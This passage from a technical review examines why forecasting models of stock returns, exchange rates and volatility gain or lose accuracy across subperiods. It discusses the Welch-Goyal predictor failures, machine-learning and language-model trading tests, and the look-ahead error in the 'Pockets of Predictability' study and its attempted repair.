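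Critics objected that out-of-sample tests have low power, so a real predictor could fail them by bad luck. Welch and Goyal replied that the models predicted poorly late in the sample, not early. Coefficients estimated on an expanding window are noisiest at the start, so a real and stable relation should forecast worst early and best late. They also struggled to find robust significance for many predictors even in each one's most favourable run of consecutive years, though choosing that run after the fact favours the predictor.

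Thirty poor years are still weaker evidence than they seem, because even the perfect forecaster in the first section would do worse than the benchmark in about one in four periods of that length. The failure of so many predictors at once is stronger evidence, but they were all used to forecast the same returns, and several are closely related. The dividend-price and earnings-price ratios, for example, have the same denominator.

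Campbell and Thompson disputed the pessimistic conclusion. They found that predictors with significant in-sample power generally beat the historical average once the forecaster imposes sensible restrictions, such as never forecasting a negative premium. These restrictions remove the most extreme forecasts, which squared error penalizes most. The gains were small, as the first section described, so the two sides disagree more about whether such gains are worthwhile than about their size.

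The forecast accuracy of the dividend-price ratio has not recovered since. *Replicating Welch & Goyal (2008)* repeats the tests for this ratio over several periods and finds no period in which the ratio convincingly beats the mean. For the most recent thirty years, the test statistics are clearly negative or close to zero.

### Newer predictors of the premium

Researchers kept proposing new predictors despite the poor results. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with 17 older variables, on data through 2021. Their samples included the years in which the original researchers had found each relation, which should have helped the predictors. Even so, more than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest performed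 poorly out-of-sample, leaving fewer than ten of the 29.

Welch and colleagues published the estimated coefficient in each half of the sample for an earlier version with data to 2020. The rows below show how much the predictors differ. The coefficients can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the forecast horizons differ between rows.

| Predictor | Forecast horizon | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
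|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | Month | 1.02 | −0.02 | −1.35% |
| Earnings-price ratio | Month | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.24% |
| Term spread | Month | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | Quarter | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarter | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Accruals | Year | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68% |

The full table has 54 rows, and some predictors appear more than once. The coefficient changed sign between the halves in 19 rows, and the out-of-sample R² was negative in 38.

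Welch and colleagues look for predictors with in-sample significance, similar coefficients in both halves of the sample, and a significantly positive out-of-sample R². If "similar" means only that the sign stayed the same, five predictors meet all three conditions in at least one row of their results: the Treasury bill rate, the investment-capital ratio, consumption growth, and two accounting measures, accruals and cash flows.

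The accruals R² of 16.68% is almost too high to be credible. Campbell and Thompson's rule of thumb compares R² with the squared Sharpe ratio, which is about 7% a year for US stocks. By that rule, an investor using the forecasts could more than triple average excess returns. Because annual data provide only one return a year, a few good forecasts in extreme years could produce an R² this high.

A stable coefficient didn't guarantee good forecasts. A predictor that Atanasov, Møller and Priestley proposed in 2020 had coefficients of −1.84 and −1.57 in the two halves and was highly significant in-sample, but its out-of-sample R² was −1.17%. Estimation error, described in the second section, can make forecasts poor even when the relation is real.

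### The premium over the business cycle

Dividing the sample into halves shows only slow or lasting changes. Rossi used the fluctuation test to look for shorter episodes in yearly data, fitting six predictors on 20-year rolling windows. No predictor showed an advantage over the historical mean in any period. All but the long-term bond yield did better than a random walk at times. The default spread, the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds, beat the random walk mainly in the 1950s.

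The choice of benchmark probably explains much of this difference. A random walk in stock prices implies a forecast of zero, but the premium has averaged nearly 5% a year. Always forecasting that average would have given a squared error about 7% lower than always forecasting zero. A regression can pick up the average through its constant term even if its predictor is useless, so beating the random walk is poor evidence that the predictor contributed anything.

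Odendahl and colleagues did find an advantage over a rolling historical mean, using monthly data from 1966 to 2011 and the threshold test from the third section. The term spread did not improve forecasts on average, but it improved them significantly when GDP growth was low. When growth was above average, the predictors tended to do worse than the benchmark. The Giacomini-White and fluctuation tests detected no difference in accuracy.

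This result fits the table above, where the term spread's coefficients are almost the same in both halves and the overall R² is almost zero. Each half contains both recessions and expansions, so a split by date would average out an advantage that exists only when growth is low.

Odendahl and colleagues note that the gains were small, and that large ones would be hard to reconcile with investors who use information well. They also point to a study by Moench and Stein that reached a similar conclusion about the term spread with a very different method. Siliverstovs's results, in which a different predictor helped mainly in recessions, point the same way. But these studies cover many of the same recessions, so they are not independent confirmations. Odendahl and colleagues also used after-the-fact labels, so their result is only a diagnosis. (The next section takes up whether good periods can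 be recognised in advance.)

### The pound-dollar exchange rate

Exchange rate forecasts have a similar history. Uncovered interest parity is the theory that the difference between two countries' interest rates predicts the change in their exchange rate. When British rates are higher than American ones, investors will hold dollars only if they expect the pound to fall enough to make up the difference.

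Rossi tested this on monthly pound-dollar data starting in 1973. The random walk's average error was 0.0245 and interest parity's was 0.0249. Rossi calls these figures mean squared errors, but they are almost certainly root mean squared errors. A mean squared error of 0.0245 would imply a typical miss of nearly 16% a month, while 2.45% is reasonable for this exchange rate. If they are root mean squared errors, interest parity's out-of-sample R² against the random walk is about −3.3%.

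Standard tests found no significant difference between the two forecasts. In the fluctuation test, however, interest parity was the better forecast in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. In Rossi's plot of the forecasts, interest parity follows the large swings in the pound somewhat better until about 1990, slightly later than in the fluctuation test.

The case for a real change in accuracy is weaker than this suggests. In the similar comparison for the pound from the previous section, the exchange-rate model had no significant advantage even in its better subperiod. The dollar rose sharply in the early 1980s and then fell sharply, so much of the evidence comes from a few large movements. A forecast that happened to get the direction of those movements right would look accurate for several years.

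### Volatility

Volatility is easier to forecast than returns, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. Many models therefore have some skill, so it is more useful to ask whether they fail under particular conditions. Chagas and colleagues, in the audit of volatility forecasts introduced in the second section, studied Bitcoin, Ether and funds that track US shares, gold and oil, using daily data from May 2021 to March 2026. They kept the last 15% of each series for testing.

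The leading models were almost equally accurate on average. Ten of the 16 had a root mean squared error that rounded to 0.025 or 0.026. Their biases in the three regimes differed more. In the table below, a positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Model | Root mean squared error | Average error | Largest average error in a regime | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network | 0.025 | −0.003 | −0.006 (intermediate) | −0.010 to −0.001 |
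| HAR with option prices, fitted to each asset | 0.025 | −0.001 | +0.004 (calm) | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| HAR | 0.026 | +0.001 | +0.002 (stress) | −0.004 to 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | −0.001 | +0.003 (calm) | 0.000 to 0.005 |

HAR is a simple regression of future volatility on average volatility over the past day, week and month. It was slightly less accurate than the LSTM on average, but it had no statistically clear bias in any regime.

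Across the 15 models with reported intervals, 11 of the 45 regime biases were significant at the 5% level. If none of the models were biased, about two would be significant by chance. The excess is large, although the models' errors are related because they all forecast the same outcomes. Where a model's largest bias was significant, its forecasts were usually too high in calm markets.

The ranking also depends on the loss function. Chagas and colleagues scored the forecasts with a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily and gives extra weight to the most volatile tenth of outcomes. Under this loss, HAR, the LSTM and a naive forecast that repeated recent volatility tied for the lowest score, even though the naive forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.032. A risk manager worried about underestimating volatility could reasonably prefer a model that has a high average error.

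The regime labels need careful interpretation because average realised volatility in the test data was slightly lower in the "stress" regime (0.0473) than in the "intermediate" one (0.0492). Extreme outcomes were also slightly less common under stress. Chagas and colleagues had ordered the regimes by a score from the training data that included falls in price as well as volatility, and prices had fallen further in the stress regime. Cryptocurrencies, which are usually more volatile than share funds, made up 66% of the intermediate observations and 43% of the stress ones.

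The audit is therefore good evidence that models with similar average errors can have different biases, but weak evidence about forecasts in the most turbulent markets. Zhong sorted days by volatility, so the comparison in the second section addresses those markets more directly.

### Machine-learning forecasts of returns

Machine-learning models can represent relations that change with market conditions, which might make their accuracy more stable. He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, tested such models on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023. They combined four neural networks with three types of output: a single forecast, a normal distribution, and a mixture of four normal distributions, which can better represent extreme returns.

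He and Zhang scored the forecasts mainly with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The table shows the percentage by which the mixture reduced this score relative to the single forecast, for a network called TimesNet. Negative values mean the mixture did worse.

| Period | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
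| Volatile 1970s | +12.5 | −2.0 | +10.0 | +13.8 |
| Dot-com bust | −2.9 | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| 2008 financial crisis | +5.2 | −1.0 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| Long bull market | +7.8 | +1.5 | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| COVID | not available | −2.6 | +7.0 | +5.4 |

He and Zhang conclude that the mixture is most valuable in crises. The results at 6 and 12 months partly support this, but those at one month do not. One month ahead, the mixture was 5.2% worse than the single normal distribution in the dot-com bust and 5.3% worse in the 2008 crisis, but 5.0% better in the bull market.

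The test periods add to the uncertainty. He and Zhang describe five 128-month periods that start 183 months apart. Counting from 1871, the second period ends in 1973, the third begins in 1977 and the last ends in early 2019. On that schedule, the 1970s results leave out most of the oil shock, and it is unclear which forecasts the COVID results cover, since the last period ends before the pandemic.

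The gains also come from describing the range of possible returns, not from predicting the return itself. He and Zhang found no statistically significant differences in squared error among the 12 models. Out-of-sample R² ranged from −3.8% to 3.7%. Up to 76% of the forecasts had the right sign, but all four single-forecast networks had identical hit rates at every horizon, as they would if they always predicted a rise.

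A trading rule based on the forecasts lost between 41% and 50% a year, while buying and holding the index gained 8%. But the rule bet on a fall whenever the model predicted a rise, so the loss is not good evidence against the forecasts.

Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026) report much larger gains in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*. They forecast the returns of six funds covering the broad US market, technology, fossil fuels, renewable energy and utilities. Their model combined a linear regression on past returns with a neural network that forecast the regression's errors. It reduced the root mean squared error by about a third compared with a standard linear model, and they report that the gains were largest during COVID and the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

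These results are hard to believe. For the fund that tracks the S&P 500, the error fell from 0.0144 to 0.0093, which is an R² of 58% relative to the linear model. The predictors discussed earlier rarely reach an R² of 1% for monthly returns. Predicting returns this well would make an investor very rich. The reported Diebold-Mariano statistics also contain two pairs of identical rows for models with different errors, so at least some of them must be wrong. Gnandi and colleagues say they used only past data, but gains this large usually mean that future data entered the forecasts by mistake. Their results for individual crises should carry little weight until someone reproduces them.

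### Foundation models and language models

Time-series foundation models learn general patterns from large datasets and can then forecast a new series without further training. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested several on daily stock returns from 94 countries and regions over 34 years. In the paper's November 2026 version, Chronos, a widely used model, had an R² of −46.9% on US returns when given only the previous five days of returns and −1.4% when given 512 days. Further training on financial data improved the five-day figure to −17.0% but worsened the 512-day figure to −1.9%. CatBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03%.

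Training the same kinds of model on financial data from the start worked better. Some versions ranked stocks about as well as CatBoost or better. An investor can profit from an accurate ranking even when the forecasts are badly scaled. But the profits depended on daily trading, and with trading costs of 0.4%, every version in the cost comparison had negative risk-adjusted returns.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) is somewhat more favourable, calling these models strong defaults when there is little data for each stock. But the models' gains over a random walk were small and infrequent, and only a minority were statistically significant. The gains also varied by company. They were clearer for Google and Amazon, while a network trained from scratch did better for Meta.

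Neither set of results separates rising markets from falling ones. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for trading strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell. Most earlier tests had covered two years or less, often with fewer than ten stocks. This study used two decades of data and more than 100 stocks, including companies that had since left the market, and the earlier advantages mostly disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose, so they lagged behind simple investments, and too aggressive when it fell, so they lost heavily.

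Even within the original test period, the results were fragile. FinMem's developers had reported that their strategy gained 62% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 20% with one language model and 5% with another. Extending the test period by two months also changed the results substantially.

Li and colleagues measured investment returns, which depend on the size and timing of trades as well as on forecasts. A strategy can lose money in a falling market because its forecasts are bad or because it holds too much stock when they are uncertain. The study also used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old, so newer language models may behave differently.

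### Why predictors stop working

A predictor may lose its accuracy because its relation with returns changed, because traders exploited the relation until it disappeared, or because the original finding was a coincidence. What a forecaster should do next depends on the cause. A relation that changed may change back, but one that traders removed will probably stay gone as long as they keep watching for it. If the original finding was a coincidence, there is no reason to expect the accuracy to recur.

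A predictor may lose accuracy because its relation to share prices changes. Rossi cites work by Pesaran and Timmermann in which oil prices were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s but not later. This is plausible, because economies have changed how much oil they use and central banks have changed how they respond to its price. The coefficients that changed sign between halves of the sample may also reflect changed relations, but a useless predictor's coefficient would change sign about half the time because it is noise in each half. In the table of Welch and colleagues, 35% changed sign, a rate between those expected of useless predictors and of strong, stable ones. This rate is only a rough guide, because researchers had selected these predictors for seeming to work.

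A predictive pattern can disappear once traders use it. If a high term spread reliably predicted a high return next month, traders who knew this would buy shares now, raising today's price and reducing next month's return. They would stop when the remaining gain just covered their costs and risk. Rossi reports Allan Timmermann's view that successful methods spread among forecasters and destroy the pattern they rely on. In support, she cites a study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White in which some trading rules stopped working soon after publication.

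The idea that predictors stop working once traders learn about them fits the dates less well for the older predictors of the equity premium. Welch and Goyal found that most of these had performed poorly since about the mid-1970s, but many of the papers that made the predictors well known appeared between 1988 and 1997. Traders may have known about some of them earlier, since Welch and Goyal trace work on dividend ratios back to 1920. But if they did, it is harder to explain why the ratios would have stopped working only in the 1970s.

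Trading can also remove only some of the predictability in returns. If shares offer high returns in recessions because few people want to bear the risk, knowing about the pattern won't make everyone willing to buy them. This may be why the term spread still helped forecast returns when growth was low.

**A chance finding.** More than a third of the newer variables lost their in-sample significance when Goyal and colleagues extended the data. This is what we should expect if many of the findings were coincidences, but it does not prove that they were. Suppose a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.0 after 40 years, followed by ten years in which it shows no relation at all. If its variance and that of returns stay the same, the t-statistic for all 50 years is about

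2.0 × √(40/50) = 1.79

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so ten blank years are enough to make a marginal result statistically insignificant, whether the original relation was a coincidence or was real and later disappeared.

Data snooping, described in the second section, makes it more likely that a predictor's success was a coincidence, and journals add to the problem because they tend to publish the predictors that work. (A later section explains how to correct for this.) Real relations will also seem to weaken after publication, because those that looked stronger by chance in the original sample are more likely to be published.

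Chance seems to best explain most of the failures to predict the equity premium. Many predictors were significant only because of one unusual episode, and the older ones began to decline too early for publication to have caused it. Individual predictors' relation to the premium may still have changed, and the business-cycle results suggest that a few relations are real but useful only some of the time. For the pound, a few years of good forecasts during unusually large movements are too little evidence to tell a changed relation from chance.

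Better evidence would come from comparing accuracy in the original sample, in the years between the end of that sample and publication, and after publication. A drop before publication would point to chance or a changed relation, because few traders would have known about the finding yet. A further drop soon after publication would point to traders acting on the finding. One predictor would not be enough, because the gap before publication is often only a few years, far too short to detect a realistic advantage. Researchers would need to pool many predictors, preferably for different markets, so that a single crash could not determine the result.

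## Can the periods of good accuracy be recognised in advance?

To profit from a forecast that works only part of the time, an investor must recognise the good periods as they happen. The business-cycle results in the previous section don't show that this is possible, because they used labels assigned after the fact. *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2023) reported that US stock returns were predictable in short "pockets", separated by long periods with no predictability, and that a forecaster could have identified the pockets in real time. Other researchers then discovered that the paper had used future data to label the pockets, and the two groups disagree about how much of the result still holds.

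### How the method finds a pocket

Farmer and colleagues used daily US stock returns up to 2016, minus the short-term interest rate. They had four predictors: the dividend-price ratio, the three-month Treasury bill rate, the term spread and the recent variance of returns. The method has three steps for each predictor:

1. Forecast the return. The forecaster regresses daily returns on the previous day's value of the predictor, using roughly the last two and a half years of data, and forecasts the next day. Repeating this every day lets the coefficient change over time.
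2. Classify the date. The forecaster calculates past loss differentials against the average of all earlier returns, and fits a trend line to roughly the last year of them. If the line is above zero at the current date, the date is in a pocket.
3. Compare the model's accuracy inside and outside the pockets.

The first two steps use a kernel, which is a rule for weighting nearby dates. The weight on a date is proportional to 1 − u², where u is its distance from the present divided by the window's length. With a four-day window, the weights on the dates one, two and three days ago are in the ratio 15 : 12 : 7. The forecaster doesn't have to assume a number of regimes or say how the coefficient moves between them.

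Farmer and colleagues measured accuracy with the Clark-West statistic, a variant of the Diebold-Mariano statistic for models that contain their benchmark as a special case. It adds the squared gap between the two forecasts to each loss differential, to offset the extra error expected from estimating a coefficient that is really zero. A value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Because of this adjustment, the statistic can be significant even when the model has larger squared errors than the benchmark.

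They also tested a trading strategy that used the model's forecast inside pockets and the historical mean outside them. Its alpha is the annual return beyond what its exposure to the market explains. These are the original results, from Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann's *Internet Appendix for "Pockets of Predictability"*:

| Predictor | Clark-West, whole sample | Inside pockets | Outside pockets | Alpha |
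|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.74 | 3.00 | −1.62 | 1.69% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.68 | 3.28 | −1.58 | 3.57% |
| Term spread | 0.15 | 3.04 | −1.52 | 3.14% |
| Recent variance | −1.49 | 2.88 | −1.77 | 2.31% |

None of the predictors helped over the whole sample, but all four were highly significant inside their pockets. A strategy that averaged the four forecasts, using each model only in its own pockets, had an alpha of 6.38% a year.

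### How a two-sided kernel uses future data

A one-sided kernel weights only earlier dates. A two-sided kernel also weights later ones, so a label that depends on it is not available in real time. The example below uses simple three-month averages instead. The invented loss differentials are −1, +2 and −4 for months 1 to 3, and the differential for month 9 is +3.

| Month | Loss differential | Mean of previous three months | One-sided label | Mean of previous, current and next month | Two-sided label |
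|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −1.0 | Outside | −0.3 | Outside |
| 5 | +5 | −1.3 | Outside | +2.0 | Pocket |
| 6 | +3 | −0.3 | Outside | +1.3 | Pocket |
| 7 | −4 | +2.0 | Pocket | −1.0 | Outside |
| 8 | −2 | +1.3 | Pocket | −1.0 | Outside |

The five loss differentials in the table average zero. With the two-sided labels, the mean loss differential is +4 inside the pocket and about −2.7 outside it. With the one-sided labels, the same forecasts give a mean of −3 inside and +2 outside.

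The two-sided label for month 5 is the same as the one-sided label for month 7. Nobody could have calculated it in month 5, because it depends on the results for months 5 and 6.

The poor result with one-sided labels is due to chance in these numbers. If the loss differentials were pure noise, the one-sided labels would show no difference on average, but the two-sided labels would show an advantage inside pockets however long the sample was, because each month's own result helps decide its label.

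This effect can be large. Suppose that 60 years of daily loss differentials are independent noise with a mean of zero, and a researcher labels each day by the average over the year centred on it. About half of the days fall in pockets, and the expected t-statistic for the mean loss differential inside them is about

0.80 × √(60/2) = 4.4

where 0.80 is the average of a standard normal variable when it is positive. A model with no skill would therefore appear to have highly significant skill in its pockets.

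### The replication

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, tried to replicate Farmer and colleagues' results and found that their code used a two-sided kernel instead of the one-sided kernel they had described. Cakici and colleagues report that correcting the error invalidates most of the study's conclusions, and that pockets, if they exist, "offer little help in forecasting market returns".

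Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, who wrote the original paper, describe the corrected results similarly in their reply, *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* (2024). With one-sided labels, many new pockets appeared, some only a day long. The forecasts inside pockets became more volatile, and the evidence that they beat the historical mean became much weaker and often disappeared. But they also note that, after the correction, the replication still found many of the strong results for two other series, the return on small companies' shares minus that on large companies' shares, and the return on cheap shares minus that on expensive ones.

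The weak corrected results resemble what Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2018) had found several years earlier in a working-paper version. They mostly looked for pockets with hindsight. Using the Treasury bill rate, they found eight pockets covering 11% of a 63-year sample, about twice the share expected by chance. They also tried to identify pockets in real time, but these forecasts were only marginally more accurate than the historical mean inside pockets and significantly less accurate outside them.

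The published study included a check that might have exposed the error. Farmer and colleagues simulated 1,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and applied their method to each. If the simulations had used two-sided labels, the average Clark-West statistic inside pockets should have been well above zero, as in the calculation above. The averages in the Internet Appendix are all between −0.41 and +0.40, so the simulations probably used correct labels while the analysis of the real data did not. In that case, the p-values of 0.00 for the results inside pockets came from comparing mislabelled real data with correctly labelled simulations, so they are not evidence against chance.

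### Where the two accounts of the error differ

Both sides agree that the code used a two-sided kernel where the paper described a one-sided one, and that the published pockets could not be identified in real time with that method. Their accounts differ on where the error occurred. Cakici and colleagues write that future information "leaks into the forecasting model", both in the draft circulated in January 2024 (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2024) and in the published version. According to Farmer and colleagues, the return forecasts in the first step always used a one-sided kernel, and future data entered only the second step, which classifies the dates.

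Farmer and colleagues explain how this could happen. They had compiled parts of the code for speed, and one compiled function, whose name suggested it was one-sided, came from an earlier version of the project that used two-sided kernels. The main program called this function to classify dates and newer, correct functions to forecast returns.

Their account is more specific, and Messore (2025), who independently reran the analysis in *Daily Returns Predictability*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, also traces the leak of future data to how the pockets were identified. But the replication's wording is defensible if "forecasting model" means the whole procedure. The trading strategy switches between the model's forecast and the historical mean depending on whether a period is labelled a pocket. Both forecasts used only past data, but the choice between them used future data,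 so an investor could not have produced the combined forecast.

The two sides also disagree about what the error implies. Farmer and colleagues argue that it affects only whether investors could have discovered the pockets in real time, not whether the pockets exist. They compare this with the finding that returns are more predictable in recessions, which is of interest even though recessions are dated after the fact.

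This comparison has a serious weakness, because recession dates don't depend on any model's forecast errors, while the two-sided pocket labels do. Good accuracy inside the pockets is therefore partly built in. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that future returns may have biased the labels and say they don't want to push the analogy too far. The leaked results are thus poor evidence either that pockets exist or that investors could have found them.

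### The smoothing repair

Farmer and colleagues argued that the corrected labels were too noisy and that smoother forecasts would solve the problem. They first limited extreme forecasts by moving the top and bottom 2.5% to the cutoff values, which is known as winsorizing. They then shrank each forecast towards zero:

smoothed forecast = raw forecast × λ / (1 + g)

Here λ is the coefficient from a regression of recent returns on the raw forecasts, limited to values between 0 and 1. It is near 1 if the forecasts have recently been the right size and 0 if they have been useless. The constant g sets the amount of extra shrinkage, and Farmer and colleagues set it to 2. For example, if the raw forecast is 0.06% and λ is 0.5, the smoothed forecast is 0.06% × 0.5/3 = 0.01%.

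They also changed the classification by replacing the trend line with a simple weighted average of past loss differentials and requiring a pocket to last at least 21 trading days. The first 21 days of each pocket did not count towards the results.

| Predictor | Number of pockets | Clark-West inside | Clark-West outside | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 54 | 1.25 | −1.03 | 2.74% |
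| Treasury bill rate | 27 | 2.29 | −1.05 | 5.48% |
| Term spread | 20 | 1.85 | −1.62 | 4.42% |
| Recent variance | 51 | 1.39 | −0.83 | 3.41% |

The statistics inside pockets are all lower than in the original study, and only two of the four are significant at the 5% level. Farmer and colleagues also directly tested the difference between inside and outside pockets, and it was significant at the 5% level for every predictor. They conclude that their main findings hold, including the explanation that investors are slow to update their beliefs about companies' future cash flows.

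Their results change little when g is 1 or 3. They are weaker when the classification uses six months of loss differentials instead of a year, and the statistics inside pockets then range from 0.53 to 1.44. With monthly data, the four statistics range from 1.23 to 1.59, so none is significant at the 5% level.

The smoothed forecasts of the difference between small and large companies' returns also did well outside pockets. When they used the Treasury bill rate, their accuracy inside and outside pockets did not differ significantly. This difference in returns may be predictable much of the time, which would make the pockets less important. For cheap and expensive shares, accuracy was more clearly concentrated in the pockets.

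### How much depends on the design

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much the repaired results depend on choices like these in a follow-up study, *The Devil in the Details*. They tried between two and six options for each of nine decisions, such as the amount of winsorizing, the value of g and the minimum length of a pocket, which gave 19,440 versions of the method. In most versions, the forecasts inside pockets were not significantly better than the historical mean at the 5% level. The version in the reply was among the best, and in the top 1% for some combinations of predictors.

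They also changed one decision at a time, starting from the version in the reply. In that version, the combined strategy, which averages the four forecasts, had an alpha of 4.51%.

| Change to the repaired method | Alpha of the combined strategy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.51% |
| Put the trend line back into the classification | 1.65% |
| Shrink forecasts towards the historical mean instead of zero | 1.05% |

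Leaving out the winsorizing cut the alpha by more than a third. Without a minimum pocket length, the alpha fell by only 0.3 points, but the Clark-West statistic was no longer significant.

Leaving out the trend can matter a great deal in real time, although Farmer and colleagues had written that it was not important to their results. When a researcher fits a line to equally weighted, independent data, the standard error of the fitted value is about twice as large at the end of the data as in the middle. A two-sided kernel classifies the date in the middle, where including a trend does not change the fitted value, but a one-sided kernel always classifies the date at the end. Fixing the leak therefore turned the trend from a harmless part of the method into a major source of noise, which is a good statistical reason to remove it.

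Shrinking the forecasts towards zero is harder to defend. If the raw forecasts have recently been useless, λ is often zero, and so is the smoothed forecast. As the third section explained, two forecasts are equally accurate when the outcome is halfway between them, so a forecast of zero is more accurate than a positive historical mean whenever the return is less than half of that mean. The average excess return in these data is about 0.03% a day, so a forecast of zero would put the market in a "pocket" whenever returns over the past year had averaged less than about 4% at an annual rate, regardless of the predictor. The strategy would then sell its shares because their forecast excess return is zero.

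Some of the alpha may therefore come from leaving the market after a poor year, rather than from dividend ratios or interest rates. The correlations between the pocket labels for different predictors rose from between −0.02 and 0.59 in the original study to between 0.6 and 0.9 after the repair, as we would expect if recent market returns now influenced all the labels. Running the same classification with a forecast of zero every day and no predictor would help test this explanation.

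Reporting 19,440 versions also has a weakness. The trend and the shrinkage target each have two options, so only a quarter of the versions avoid both of the most damaging choices. This partly explains why most versions fail, and some of the alternatives are less reasonable than others. Still, an investor choosing a version in 1980 would not have known which decisions would matter.

One of the nine decisions also involved future data, because the 2023 trading strategy scaled its investments with a constant that Farmer and colleagues had estimated from the whole sample. Cakici and colleagues consider this less serious than the leak in the labels because it affects only the trading results.

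### Performance since 1990 and trading costs

Most of the gains came from the early part of the data. Cakici and colleagues divided the sample at 1990 and found that the typical alpha across their 19,440 versions was positive before then and close to zero afterwards. The version in the reply performed much better than this in the later period, but only when trading costs are ignored. The following table shows its alphas for 1990 to 2016, with costs as a percentage of the amount traded.

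| Strategy | No costs | Costs of 0.05% | Costs of 0.10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 3.28% | 0.63% | −2.02% |
| Treasury bill rate | 5.63% | 3.45% | 1.27% |
| Term spread | 5.05% | 2.84% | 0.63% |
| Recent variance | 4.59% | 2.37% | 0.16% |
| Average of the four forecasts | 4.85% | 1.84% | −1.16% |

All of these except the dividend-price strategy were significant at the 5% level without costs, but none were significant with costs of 0.05%. Cakici and colleagues estimate that an investor trading index funds or futures would pay less than 0.05% per trade, so the middle column is more relevant. Its alphas are positive and some are large, but they are too uncertain to show that the strategy would have made money.

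The estimated effect of costs also differs between the studies. In the Internet Appendix, costs of 0.10% reduced the combined strategy's alpha only from 6.38% to 5.95%. In the follow-up, the same costs reduced it from 4.51% to −0.29% over the full sample. More frequent changes of label probably don't explain the difference, because a strategy that ignores the labels and always uses the average of the four models' forecasts shows a similar one. Costs of 0.10% reduced that strategy's alpha by 0.44 percentage points in the original study and 3.91 in the follow-up. Either the smoothing greatly increased trading or the two groups calculated costs differently. Until someone reconciles the figures, the size of the cost problem is uncertain.

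### Is the repaired result an independent test?

The repair is not an independent test of whether pockets can be recognised in advance, because Farmer and colleagues designed it after they knew that the corrected method had failed, and they tested it on the same returns. The labels no longer leak future data, and each smoothed forecast uses only past data, but they chose this way of smoothing with hindsight from the whole sample.

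How much this matters depends on how many alternatives they considered and how much the results varied between them. Shrinkage is a standard remedy for noisy forecasts, and a researcher could have chosen it before seeing any results. But according to the follow-up, an earlier draft of the reply shrank forecasts towards the historical mean and allowed λ to range from −0.5 to 1.5. The final version shrank them towards zero and limited λ to between 0 and 1, and both changes improved the results. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but the significance levels in the reply are not adjusted for them.

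The corrected results support a much weaker claim than the original study made. They provide some evidence that forecasts of the US market were more accurate in certain periods, and that past accuracy helped to identify those periods, mainly before 1990. This evidence is too weak to show that an investor could rely on the method today. The results for small and cheap shares are more robust, since many of them survived the correction before any smoothing was applied, but they also come from the same historical data.

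A better test would apply the repaired method, unchanged, to returns after 2016. Messore extended the data to 2024 and found that smoothing only partly restored the performance lost when the leak was removed. This rerun is useful, but it is not an independent test either, because more than nine-tenths of the sample comes from years already available to the earlier studies.

The new years alone would not settle the question. In the reply, the alpha of the Treasury bill strategy had a t-statistic of 4.01 over about 57 years of forecasts. If that alpha were entirely real and equally strong since, the expected t-statistic for the eight years from 2017 to 2024 would be

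4.01 × √(8/57) = 1.5

This is below the 5% threshold, so a disappointing result over those years would not refute the method. Testing it in other countries would provide more data sooner, as long as the researchers kept every setting from the US version. But stock markets tend to fall together, so twenty countries would provide much less evidence than twenty independent markets.

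## How can subperiod comparisons mislead model selection?

The pockets results changed a great deal with reasonable changes in design. Any subperiod comparison involves such design decisions, including where the evaluation sample begins and what counts as a regime. Each extra subperiod also gives every model another chance to look good or bad by luck. A researcher may therefore credit a useless model with skill in one regime, or reject a good model because it lost in another. Reducing the risk of one mistake usually increases the risk of the other.

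### Lucky wins

Suppose that a model and its benchmark are equally accurate, and a researcher compares them in ten independent subperiods with a one-sided 5% test. The chance that the model beats the benchmark significantly in at least one subperiod is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Choosing among several models makes this worse. A model's z-score here is its mean loss differential divided by its standard error. If 20 independent models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, each has an expected z-score of zero in any regime, but the highest of the 20 z-scores averages about 1.87 and exceeds the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645 about 64% of the time.

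Such a lead, though due to luck, can look large. In the third section's example of a decade with 12 crisis months, the standard error of the mean loss differential was 0.77 in calm months and 11.5 in crisis months. The best of 20 useless models would appear, on average, to reduce squared error by 1.87 × 0.77 = 1.4 in calm months, which is 9% of the benchmark's squared error. In crisis months the apparent reduction would be 21.5, or more than a fifth of the benchmark's.

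The researcher might then build a strategy that switches to the best model for each regime. If the k regimes are equally long and equally noisy, the strategy's expected z-score over the whole sample is

1.87 × √k

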